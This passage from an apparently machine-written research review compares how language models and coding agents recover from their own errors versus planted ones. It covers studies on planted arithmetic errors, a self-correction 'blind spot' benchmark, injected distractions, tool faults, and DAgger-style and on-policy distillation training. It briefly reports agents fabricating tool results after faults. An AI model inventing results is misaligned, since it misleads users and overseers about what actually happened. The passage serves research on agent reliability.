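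Recovery should also become less likely as the delay grows, for both kinds of error. To test this fairly, the experimenter needs realistic steps between the planted error and the test, such as steps copied from runs where the agent made the same mistake and went as long without noticing it. With these steps, most of the difference between planted and own errors should disappear. To find out why delay is harmful, the experimenter could continue one group of runs with the full history and start another from the same damaged environment with a neutral summary of the task so far. If the agent is misled by the history, the second group should recover more often, as Letta's results with terminal tasks suggest. If the main problem is the damage to the environment, both groups should do about equally badly.

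## Experiments on recovery from own and injected errors

Wu and colleagues came closest to testing these predictions directly, in a December 2025 study. They trained small models to correct planted errors, then gave them errors that a closely related model had made by itself. The models corrected far fewer of these, even in a task where the planted errors closely resembled the natural ones.

### Training on planted errors

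The models came from the Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families and had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They learned to multiply two four-digit numbers in written steps and to solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles that a player can finish by always filling a cell for which only one number is left.

Wu and colleagues trained two versions of each model. One version saw only correct solutions. For the other, 20% of the solutions contained between one and four planted errors, each at a randomly chosen step. Every planted error took up three lines:

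1. A wrong step, such as 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252. (The right answer is 96,252.)
2. The words "Ah! I made a mistake."
3. The correct step.

The training loss ignored the wrong step, so the model learned to announce and correct the mistake without learning to make it.

To make the multiplication errors realistic, they studied the mistakes that models make after training on correct solutions. Half of the errors they planted in additions were carrying mistakes, and the rest changed one or two digits or shifted the result by at most 100. They then took 100 natural errors from each model trained on correct solutions and generated 10,000 planted errors for each step where one had occurred. The planted errors included the model's exact wrong result for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors, 96.0% of Llama's and 99.0% of Gemma's.

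In the main test, the researchers cut a solution off just after its first error and had the model trained on planted errors continue it. The continuation succeeded only if its first line flagged the mistake and its second gave the correct step.

| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognised | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognised | 83% | 20% |
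| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognised | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |

The extra training also improved the models' overall accuracy only slightly. Accuracy rose by less than 5% in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by roughly 10% for Qwen2.5 and Llama but did not rise for Gemma.

These results fit the prediction that training on injected errors mostly helps with similar injected errors. They are less direct evidence about a model's own errors, because the natural errors came from the sister model trained only on correct solutions. Using that model's errors probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. The two versions share a starting point and most of their training data, so they are likely to get many of the same steps wrong. But the tested model would have got some of the sister model's failed steps right, whereas its own errors are all at steps it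 got wrong.

In this test, a model counted as recognizing an error only if it used one fixed phrase. This probably didn't distort the results, because Wu and colleagues never saw a model correct a step without first using the phrase. A similar requirement would distort a test of agents, though. In the runs that Duan and colleagues annotated, agents undid 725 errors, 172 of them without a separate moment of recognition. A test that required agents to announce an error before correcting it would miss almost a quarter of those recoveries.

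### What differed if the errors matched

Unfamiliar wrong answers can't explain much of the gap in multiplication, because the planted errors included nearly all of the natural ones. The earlier steps can't explain it either, because Wu and colleagues cut each solution off at its first error, so those steps were correct in both conditions.

The most likely explanation is where the errors occurred. Planted errors fall on random steps, most of which the model could do correctly, so a wrong number usually conflicts with the model's own calculation. Natural errors fall on steps that are hard for models. If the tested model would also have added 9,872 and 86,380 to get 106,252, the wrong sum will match its own calculation.

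The failed corrections support this explanation. Qwen2.5 flagged a mistake after 78% of the natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and it often failed by repeating the same wrong step. The simple model of repeated decisions assumes that an agent's second try after a mistake is independent of the first. Here the second try tended to repeat the first, which makes errors at hard steps even more difficult to correct than that model implies. Sampling tokens instead of always taking the most likely one changed correction rates very little.

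It is unclear how often the models repeated their original errors. Wu and colleagues write that a model that announced a mistake but failed to fix it almost always repeated the original step. They also write that Qwen2.5 repeated the original error in 25% of its failures on natural multiplication errors. But it had announced the mistake in 63% of those failures (38 of every 60), so the two statements can't both be true of this test.

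Two facts count against the explanation from location. Wu and colleagues tried more complex ways of choosing where to plant errors, but correction did not improve. They do not describe these methods, so perhaps none of them concentrated errors on the steps the model gets wrong. The planted errors also match natural ones less closely than the coverage figures suggest. An error counted as covered if it turned up once in 10,000 draws for the same step, but in training a model sees very few errors at any one step. For Qwen2.5, the match was close even by a stricter measure, since in 70% of cases a single draw had more than a 15% chance of producing the exact error. For Gemma, this was true in only 30% of cases.

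An experimenter could settle the question by planting the same kinds of error both at steps the sister model gets wrong and at steps it gets right. If location explains the gap, models should recognise far fewer of the errors at the steps the sister model gets wrong, even though a program wrote all of them.

The Sudoku results are harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues checked whether planted errors matched natural ones only for multiplication. Half of the planted Sudoku errors were invalid moves, such as placing a number twice in a row. The other half filled a cell that still had several possible numbers. If the natural errors were mostly of one kind, the fall from 94% to 8% could partly reflect that mismatch. Filling a cell early can also put the right number there by luck, leaving no error to recover from.

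Sudoku was added to test whether models miss their arithmetic errors because checking a sum is about as hard as doing it. A model that can't do a sum can't be expected to catch a mistake in it. Checking a Sudoku move is much easier than finding one, but recognition of natural errors collapsed there too, so the difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation.

Wu and colleagues also asked language models to write more realistic mistakes, but the models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural. Experimenters who use a language model to plant errors in agents' transcripts may run into the same problems.

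### The same error in two turns

Tsui approached the problem from the other side, by keeping the error the same and changing who appears to have made it. In the 2026 version of Self-Correction Bench, a chat model receives a question and a wrong answer. In one condition the wrong answer is part of the user's message, and the model replies to it. In the other it is the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The blind spot is

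$$B = 1-\frac{\Pr(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in the model's turn})}{\Pr(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in the user's turn})}.$$

A value of 0 means the turn makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model corrects the error only when it seems to be the user's.

The test has three sets of errors. The first contains 286 trivial mistakes, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The second contains 1,313 grade-school maths problems, and for each one GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into a correct solution. The third contains 448 harder problems with real mistakes made by language models other than the one being tested. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 models that do not reason privately before answering.

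| Errors | In the user's turn | In the model's turn | In the model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths, borrowed errors | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. Some models corrected almost no errors in their own turn. For example, Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off corrected 0.4% of the trivial mistakes. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models usually had the knowledge they needed.

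Tsui injects errors to help distinguish whether a model that leaves its own mistake in place lacks the knowledge to correct it or has the knowledge and fails to use it. The first problem calls for a more capable model, and the second for different training or prompting. If the model corrects the same mistake in a user's message, it must have the knowledge. Natural errors alone don't support this conclusion, because a model is most likely to make them where it lacks knowledge.

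However, moving the error changes both its apparent author and whether more text is expected. A user's message calls for a reply, whereas a reply that already gives an answer looks finished. In Tsui's example, the model's turn reads "The answer is 3", and the model ends its turn there. "Wait" may work partly because it makes stopping unnatural. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary the author and the position in the conversation separately. By contrast, after an agent edits `display.py`, its software returns the result and the agent has to write another turn, so it can't leave the mistake uncorrected just by stopping. The 64.5% figure may therefore overstate the problem for agents.

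Tsui also took the average difference in a model's activations between the two conditions and used it to shift the activations from one condition towards the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the correction rate for grade-school maths errors in the model's turn from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size left it at 1.9%. The experiment confirms that the model could correct more errors than it did without the shift. It does not show whether authorship or position prevented those corrections, since the shift combines the two.

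Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own turn. This fits the prediction that mistakes in the history affect reasoning models less, as Sinha and colleagues found with running totals. Exceptions included a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had a 49% blind spot on the trivial mistakes. Closed models are harder to test because most do not let users write the beginning of a reply. Two that did, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had average blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%, but both are now several generations old.

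### A model's own errors in the user's turn

Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and failed to correct, and put them into the user's message. The models then corrected 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question. Tsui treats these rates as lower bounds on the share of a model's own uncorrected errors that it had the knowledge to catch.

These figures can be compared with the other results, though Tsui does not make this comparison. The error is in the user's turn in every case, so only the errors and the problems differ.

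| Error in the user's turn | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, grade-school maths | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Borrowed, harder maths | 18.1% | 57.6% |
| Own, all maths problems | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Own, without the two hardest sets of problems | 12.4% | 12.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B corrected nine out of ten injected errors but about one in sixteen of its own. The argument about hard decisions predicts a difference in this direction. The blind spot can't be the cause, because none of these errors appeared in the model's turn.

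The size of the gap is less informative. The problems differ in difficulty, and removing the hardest ones only partly corrects for this. The models' own errors also come only from answers they got wrong in the end, which introduces selection bias, while the borrowed errors include many on problems these models could solve.

Someone trying to predict an agent's behavior, though, is interested in the mixture of missing and unused knowledge. If the coding agent chose `display.py` because it misunderstood how the shop rounds its amounts, making the edit look like someone else's work probably wouldn't help. Tsui acknowledges this limit and warns that the 64.5% reflects the design of the test, not how often deployed models leave their own mistakes uncorrected.

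*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes a test of recovery from models' own errors, using 131 maths questions that each of five models had answered both correctly and incorrectly in 32 attempts. For each question, the experimenters cut off one of the model's wrong answers at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and had the model continue 32 times from each point. Because the model sometimes solves the question, a failure to recover is unlikely to be due to missing knowledge. The shortest pieces may end before the mistake, so some may not be error states. Planting errors at the same points in the same questions would allow a direct comparison of own and injected errors.

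### Is correction a general habit?

Some training results suggest that error correction is partly a general habit, although the failure that Wu and colleagues found might suggest that models learn to correct only the particular errors they practise on.

Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 texts by reasoning models, which often stop to question or correct themselves. The blind spot fell by 76.0%, partly because the model got worse at correcting errors in the user's turn on two of the three sets, which shrinks the ratio. But the model also got much better at correcting errors in its own turn. The share it corrected in grade-school maths rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, even though more than 98% of the texts had nothing to do with maths. The test errors were planted or borrowed, so it remains unknown whether the habit also helps with mistakes that the fine-tuned model makes itself.

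*Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes models pretrained on synthetic grade-school maths problems, with mistakes inserted into the solutions and each one corrected immediately. These models were more accurate than models pretrained on solutions without mistakes, and they rarely made mistakes of their own, even when the training data contained a great many. The paper concludes that models need such data during pretraining to learn to correct errors.

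This contradicts Wu and colleagues less than it seems to. They fine-tuned finished models on about 40,000 solutions, which may have been too late or too little to teach a new skill. The two studies also emphasise different outcomes. Accuracy can rise because a model makes fewer mistakes or because it corrects more of them, and recovery is hard to observe in a model that rarely makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues measured recovery separately, and their Sudoku models also became somewhat more accurate while recognising few natural errors.

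The kind of correction may also matter. In the reasoning-model texts Tsui used, expressions of doubt take many forms and appear at many points, sometimes well after a mistake. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, taught a single phrase that always came directly after a wrong step. A model can learn that pattern by detecting steps that seem out of place, without learning to question steps that seem right. Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised training needs either errors much closer to the model's own or richer guidance on trying a different approach.

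### Distractions from other models

If a model's own errors are harder to recover from because they are text it was likely to write, the source of a distraction should affect recovery even when the content is equally unhelpful. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, partially test this with 15 open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They stopped a model partway through a correct solution, inserted the words "Wait. Let me think" and a piece of reasoning about a different question, and let it continue. A model recovers if it returns to the original question and answers it correctly.

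In the main test, the inserted reasoning came from the model itself. Li and Goyal repeated the test with reasoning from five other models, chosen at random. On maths questions that every model could reliably solve, the average recovery rate was 74.9% with the model's own text and 74.4% with other models' text. The largest difference for any model was about eight percentage points, and that model recovered less often from its own text.

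This is evidence against a large effect of authorship, at least when the reasoning is plainly about something else, but it is weaker evidence about real mistakes. A model is very unlikely to write about an unrelated question in the middle of a solution, so even its own reasoning is out of place there. The distractions also had no connection to the steps that are hard for the model. If the argument about weak spots is right, the model's own text and borrowed text should be about equally harmful here.

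Another of Li and Goyal's tests gives more direct evidence that difficulty matters. They grouped the questions by how many of eight ordinary attempts a model had got right. Qwen3-1.7B recovered from 40.9% of distractions on questions it had solved once, and from 91.3% on questions it had solved every time. A rough calculation shows how this could bias a recovery rate. If the questions were spread evenly over the eight levels of difficulty, the model would recover from 65.5% of distractions planted at random. If the distractions instead occurred in proportion to how often the model fails each question, as its own errors do, it would recover from 53.4%. Some of this difference arises because the model still has to solve the question after it dismisses the distraction, but agents also have to complete their task after recovering from an error.

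Models that were good at a task did not always recover well. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average score on the maths benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered from only 33.4% of distractions. Qwen3-1.7B, with an average of 59.9%, recovered from 98.4%. Distractions did the most harm at the start of the reasoning, before the model had restated the question. R1-Qwen-32B recovered from 21.0% of distractions there, but from 74.5% when Li and Goyal kept the model's original first paragraph. The rest of the history can therefore affect recovery far more than who wrote the distraction.

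Longer distractions reduced recovery in some models but not others. On a mixed set of questions, doubling their length cut the recovery rate of R1-Qwen-1.5B from 36% to 22%, averaged over the same positions, but left Qwen3-1.7B at about 72%. This gives mixed support to the prediction that models recover less often the longer they have followed a mistake. Bu and colleagues found a more consistent decline in desktop tasks, where a delay also leaves more damage to repair.

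Training affected recovery even when it left benchmark scores much the same. Small models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's correct solutions also recovered poorly, while those trained on other teachers' correct solutions recovered better. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap. Li and Goyal suggest this is because it exposes a model to its own failed attempts, although they did not test that explanation. If they are right, practice on a model's own errors can carry over to injected distractions, even though Wu and colleagues found little transfer in the other direction.

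*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) similarly inserts an unhelpful thought at the start of a model's private reasoning. It measures recovery as the gap between the model's accuracy with and without the thought. According to Li and Goyal, research with uninformative, irrelevant, misdirecting and incorrect thoughts found that models tended to follow the injected reasoning instead of abandoning it. Planted errors can therefore be hard to recover from, even when they differ from the model's own mistakes.

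### Agents' own errors and tool faults

Most of the evidence so far comes from models answering single questions. Studies of agents in 2026 have usually examined either natural errors or injected faults, but not both, so the two are hard to compare.

Newer models seem to recover better from natural errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still led the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Duan and colleagues counted only desktop tasks on which all three of their models had made errors. It undid 64.4% of its errors on those tasks, compared with 43.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 52.7% for Kimi K2.5.

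Their data also suggest a way to judge whether planted errors are realistic. They trained a system to predict, from the task and up to five steps ending at the error, whether an agent would undo it. For each of the three models, the system scored between 73 and 74 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to errors the agent undid and errors it did not. Some of what makes an error hard to undo is therefore visible as soon as it happens. An experimenter could run such a predictor on planted errors to see whether they look as hard to undo as natural ones, although a predictor trained on natural errors might misjudge planted ones.

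*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested how agents handle injected faults when they call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface. It covered all 1,350 combinations of three agent frameworks, two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model, three fault conditions, 25 tasks and three random seeds. Under faults, the larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. The framework's own error handling seemed to matter more than model size.

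Recovering from tool faults may be a separate skill from recovering from one's own mistakes, since the framework can retry a failed call without the model's help but can't detect that the model has edited the wrong file. The two studies don't establish this, however, because they have no models or tasks in common, and a newer model differs from its predecessor in more than size.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents sometimes made up a result even when the tool's error message was in their context. After a silent fault, such as a partly missing result, they had no message to respond to. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark, ReliabilityBench, in which an agent designed to reflect on its failures was less robust under combined stress than a simpler one. An experimenter who injects only faults with clear messages may therefore still see many failures, for reasons that have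 little to do with how the agent handles its own mistakes.

In *Recovery-Bench*, agents take over terminal runs that other agents failed. GPT-5 did comparatively badly when starting tasks afresh but considerably better when taking over a failed run. Models can therefore rank differently on recovery than on ordinary performance, but the test doesn't measure how GPT-5 would handle a failed run of its own.

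None of these agent studies tests the same agent on both its own errors and planted ones in the same tasks. The predictions for current frontier agents therefore rest on theory and on experiments with smaller models.

### The results side by side

| Study | Source of errors | Held fixed | Result | Prediction it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Planted, and natural errors from a sister model | Tested model, task, correct history before the error | Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of planted and 40% of natural multiplication errors | Training on injected errors helps most with similar injected errors: supported |
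| Tsui, two turns | Planted and borrowed | Question and wording of the error | Blind spot of 64.5%, with little or none in reasoning models | Mistakes in the history affect reasoning models less: supported |
| Tsui, user's turn only | Planted, borrowed and own | Tested model and apparent author | Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5%, 57.6% and 6.4% | Own errors are harder: supported, but the problems and their selection differ |
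| Tsui, fine-tuning | Planted and borrowed | Test questions and starting model | Blind spot fell by 76.0% after mostly non-mathematical training | Correction is a general habit: partly supported |
| *Physics of Language Models* | Planted in pretraining data | Type of maths problem | Higher accuracy and few new mistakes | Training on injected errors helps: supported for accuracy, unclear for recovery |
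| Li and Goyal, source of text | The model's own or other models' reasoning about another question | Tested model, type of distraction, set of questions | Recovery of 74.9% and 74.4% | Own text is harder to reject: not supported for irrelevant text |
| Li and Goyal, difficulty | The model's own reasoning about another question | Tested model and type of distraction | Qwen3-1.7B recovered from 40.9% on its hardest questions and 91.3% on its easiest | Recovery is lower at weak spots: supported |
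| Duan and colleagues | Own | Set of tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 undid 64.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 43.8% | None directly, as there were no planted errors |
| *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* | Injected tool faults | Tasks, frameworks and fault conditions | The larger model was no more tolerant of faults | None directly, as there were no own errors |
| *Recovery-Bench* | Borrowed, from failed runs | Starting environments and histories | GPT-5 did comparatively better in recovery than from a fresh start | None directly, as it does not separate own errors from borrowed ones |

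## Training agents on error states they reach themselves

Another way to test this account is to change what an agent trains on. If an agent does badly after its own mistakes because its training data rarely contain the states that follow them, then adding those states, paired with good actions, should help more than adding the same amount of expert data. In the RoTS comparison, training on agents' mistakes helped more than training on people's mistakes, but the agents' mistakes came from models other than the one being trained. More recent studies use states that the trained model reached itself. Most find a benefit, although they usually measure task success rather than recovery. The benefit can disappear when the teacher handles the student's mistakes badly.

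### An expert takes over

Lauffer and colleagues call their method on-policy expert corrections. It works as follows:

1. The student starts a coding task and works until a turn chosen at random between 0 and 30.
2. The expert takes over, with the student's history rewritten in its own format, and finishes the run.
3. Software discards the run if the final code fails the task's tests or if the student finished before the switch. It also discards runs that repeat an identical action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row.
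4. The student trains on the expert's turns. Its own turns stay in the history, but the training loss ignores them, which Lauffer and colleagues call masking.

If the switch in the invoice task came after turn 20, the expert would inherit 13 turns of work on `display.py`, and the student would learn from how the expert undid that work. DAgger's labels don't change the run, whereas here the expert finishes it, so developers can check the whole run with tests. However, DAgger's no-regret guarantee no longer applies.

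The student in the larger experiment was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the expert. The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Further training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
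| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs, no masking | 31.8% |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 expert runs, no filter for repetition | 36.4% |

The agent trained on the mixture of 961 corrections and 961 expert runs solved 15 more tasks than the one trained on 3,000 expert runs, and 23 more than the one trained on 2,000. The covariate-shift account predicts such a gain. But a score near 37% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

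Without masking, nearly all of the benefit disappeared, presumably because the student was also learning to reproduce its own mistakes. Training the 32B student only on its own runs made it considerably worse, even though all of those runs had passed the tests. The states the student reached were therefore useful only when the expert supplied the actions. For a 7B student, however, masking made no difference.

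If unfamiliar states help the student learn, later switches should help more, because the student has had longer to drift. Lauffer and colleagues trained the 32B student separately on three sets of 372 corrections, each mixed with 372 expert runs. The student solved 31.0% of tasks when the switches came at turns 0 to 6, 32.4% at turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% at turns 16 to 30. The results follow the predicted order, but the first and last sets differ by only eight tasks.

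The data also contain fewer serious error states than the method's name suggests. Because the switch comes at a random turn, the student has often made no mistake yet. The test filter then removes runs in which the expert could not fix the student's mistakes. In the main round of data collection, 62.3% of runs passed, compared with 36% when the student worked alone. The remaining error states are therefore mostly ones Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recover from, so the student gets little practice with the worst ones.

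### Measuring the drift

Lauffer and colleagues also measured how far students drift from the expert. They ran the expert and two students, both trained by cloning it, 50 times each on 10 problems. A separate model turned the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding, which is similar for texts with similar content. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to groups of ten student histories and another to groups of ten expert histories, and calculated the Fréchet distance between them:

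$$\lVert\mu_S-\mu_E\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

The first term compares the average embeddings *μ* of the student and the expert, and the second compares their covariance matrices Σ. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between two random groups of the expert's own runs stayed very low throughout, so chance differences between runs can't explain the rise.

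However, two programmers who fix the same bug equally well can leave different transcripts. If the student writes longer explanations than the expert, or prints whole files where the expert searches for a line, their embeddings will differ more with each turn even if neither makes a mistake. Comparing the expert with itself doesn't control for this, because both sets of runs share a style. Run length may also matter, because the quick runs have ended by turn 50. If students and experts finish at different rates, the remaining histories come from different mixtures of problems.

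The measure therefore shows that the student's histories become increasingly unlike the expert's, which is the first half of covariate shift. It doesn't show that the student acts worse in them. One could check this by comparing the student's successful and failed runs with the expert's at the same turn. If the successful runs drift as far as the failed ones, most of the distance is probably harmless.

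### Mixing turns within a run

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to the original DAgger. In coding tasks, a teacher model acts as the expert, labeling every turn and taking some randomly chosen turns itself. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model. In a second version, the student acts for up to 40 turns and then the teacher finishes the task. This is much like expert corrections, except that the student's turns also receive labels.

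The comparison includes on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone and learns to match the teacher's probability for each token. The table shows the share of tasks solved out of the 466 in SWE-bench Verified that ran on the researchers' system.

| Training method | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised training on teacher's runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
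| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher mixed by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Mixing by turn did best at both sizes, but the methods were not trained on the same data. Supervised training used 684 runs that had passed the tests. The mixing methods used up to 512 runs in each of five rounds and kept any run that ended in a valid submission, right or wrong. Reinforcement learning used only 293 tasks. On-policy distillation is the best control because it had the same number of rounds, filter and training settings as mixing by turn. Mixing by turn beat it by 3.9 points with the smaller student and 3.6 with the larger, or about 17 or 18 tasks in each case.

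It is less clear that the gain came from the student's own error states. The teacher's share of turns started at 100%, fell to 80% and then stayed at 60% for the last three rounds. DAgger's theory requires that share to approach zero. At 60%, the student acts alone from turn 9 through turn 20 in only about one run in 60,000. It averages fewer than two turns in a row, so the teacher would usually have a chance to restore `display.py` almost at once. The version in which the student starts alone reaches much older mistakes, yet it helped less. If the gain came mainly from practice with long-standing mistakes, that version should have helped more, unless the teacher gives worse labels after reading a long flawed history.

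To test for covariate shift, Li and colleagues had each trained 4B student attempt 100 tasks and measured its KL divergence from the teacher on the histories it reached. This measure is similar to $\varepsilon_\pi$, the learner's error rate on its own states in the recoverability bound. Under supervised training, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126. With either mixing method, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there, roughly 20% below the final figure for supervised training.

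The divergence between student and teacher fits the covariate-shift account better than the embedding distance does, because it compares the two models' actions after the same history. However, it still counts differences in style as disagreement, and a low value is a good sign only if the teacher's own actions would be good. If the student has read the same file five times and the teacher, given that history, also predicts a sixth read, the divergence will be low even though the agent is stuck.

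### A score for every token

On-policy distillation takes the same states as DAgger without the teacher's turns. The student writes a whole response *y* to a prompt *x*, and the teacher reads it without changing anything. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student, $\pi_T$ the teacher and $y_{<t}$ the student's text before token *t*. Suppose the student gives a 40% chance to a token that begins another edit to `display.py`, and the teacher gives it 5%. That token contributes ln(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1, to the loss when the student samples it, and training makes it less likely. If the teacher had given it 60%, the contribution would be negative and training would make it more likely.

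The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the method as a response to exposure bias, because the student trains on the prefixes it will meet in use. The method gives the student feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score for the whole run. But developers need the teacher's probabilities, which the makers of closed models often don't provide, while DAgger needs only the teacher's written actions.

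Both methods rely on the teacher to respond well to the student's mistakes, but a language-model teacher that has read 13 turns about `display.py` may give a high probability to a fourteenth turn about it.

### When the teacher is the one out of distribution

In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this problem reversed exposure bias. The teacher, rather than the student, now has to work from text it would not have written.

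Their first piece of evidence is weak. They found that the student consistently gave higher probability than the teacher to the tokens in the student's own solutions to maths problems. This would be true on average of any two different models, however good the teacher, because the average of $\ln \pi_S - \ln \pi_T$ over the student's own samples is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. They also found that the teacher's predictions after the student's text differed from its predictions after its own text, and that the difference grew with the length of the text. But the next words will differ anyway when two solutions take different routes.

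A more direct test is to give the teacher the first part of a student's solution and see whether it can finish with the right answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with competition maths problems in *Meet Students Where They Are*. The teacher was Qwen3-4B, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a version without the same later training. The table shows averages over five sets of problems, and its third column gives results for the same teacher after the extra training described below.

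| Share of the student's solution kept | Original teacher | Teacher trained on student prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| 25% | 32.8% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 49.9% |
| 75% | 24.8% | 48.6% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 47.7% |

The student alone gets 12.5% right at every cut because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a student that continues its own text is just finishing its original run. The original teacher's lead over the student therefore shrinks from 48.5 points to 9.9 by the last row. With a second pair of models, the teacher fell from 46.6% to 36.5%, while its student scored 29.6%. On-policy distillation improved that student by only 0.6 points, which makes sense if the teacher had little to add in the states where it provided supervision.

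Not all of these drops reflect failures to recover from errors. Zhang and colleagues count any right answer after a prefix as a recovery, whether or not the prefix contains a mistake. They also did not test the teacher on equally long prefixes written by itself or another model. Most of Qwen3-4B's drop comes in the first quarter of the solution. This may be because the student goes wrong early, or because the student's short, plain style stops the teacher from reasoning as carefully as it would on its own.

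In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 904 competition maths problems that a Qwen3-1.7B student got wrong at least a quarter of the time and trained the student on those alone, using on-policy distillation. Accuracy on new problems fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the student's divergence from the teacher shrank during training. If each change were equally likely to be up or down, all eight would move in the same direction only 0.8% of the time. The same training code improved a weaker student from 43.6% to 48.2% on grade-school maths, so a bug is unlikely to explain the falls.

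Yang and colleagues suggest that a teacher model given a flawed prefix recommends how to continue it rather than how to correct it. The result fits this explanation, but it also fits others. Most of the tests used only 30 problems, and three repeats of one configuration gave changes of −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. The eight configurations share models and training problems, so their results are not fully independent. They also exclude a ninth configuration, in which distillation made up for the damage done by an earlier training step. Hard problems also differ from easy ones in ways other than the number of mistakes in the prefixes. An experiment could isolate the effect of the mistakes by keeping the problems the same and varying only whether the student's prefix contains mistakes.

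In coding tasks, on-policy distillation roughly doubled the 4B student's success rate and more than tripled the 8B student's, so the teacher's advice was useful there. It is likely to be least useful when the student is much weaker than the teacher and has been pursuing a wrong approach for a long time.

### Adapting the teacher or avoiding bad histories

To address this, Zhang and colleagues train the teacher first. They cut the student's solutions at random points, have the teacher continue, and use reinforcement learning to reward right answers. This training raised the teacher Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 28.9% to 49.9% when it continued from halfway through a student's solution. A student that learned from this adapted teacher scored 35.3%, compared with 31.5% with the original teacher. When the teacher instead got the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, the student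 scored 32.0%, so the choice of starting states mattered more than the additional training. With the second pair of models, students of the adapted teacher scored less than one point higher than students of the teacher trained on ordinary problems.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, do the opposite and keep the teacher in familiar territory. Their method, ReOPD, replays a recorded run by the teacher up to some step and lets the student write only the next action, which the teacher then scores. Nobody executes that action, so training needs no tools or environments. They justify the method with a bound on the gap between the loss that developers would like to measure and the loss they train on:

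$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\sum_{t}\Bigl(2B\,\mathrm{TV}(d_S^t,\rho_t)+\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho_t}[\epsilon_T(h)]\Bigr).$$

Here $d_S^t$ is the distribution of the student's histories at step *t*, $\rho_t$ is the distribution of histories used in training, and *B* is the largest possible loss. The quantity $\epsilon_T(h)$ is how much the loss changes when the teacher's advice after history *h* replaces ideal advice. Training on the student's own histories removes the first term, but the second may then be large. Training on the teacher's histories has the reverse effect. ReOPD picks early steps more often because the two models' histories differ less there. It weights step *t* in proportion to $\kappa^t$, so with *κ* = 0.8, the tenth step gets about 13% of the weight of the first.

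The bound is useful for describing the trade-off, but it can't show which choice is better. Two language models' complete histories rarely match after a few steps, so the first term is close to its maximum for anything except the student's own runs. The experiments are more informative. Liao and colleagues report that ReOPD matched on-policy distillation on search tasks and did better on maths with a Python tool when the student was much weaker than the teacher. It was also at least four times faster per run.

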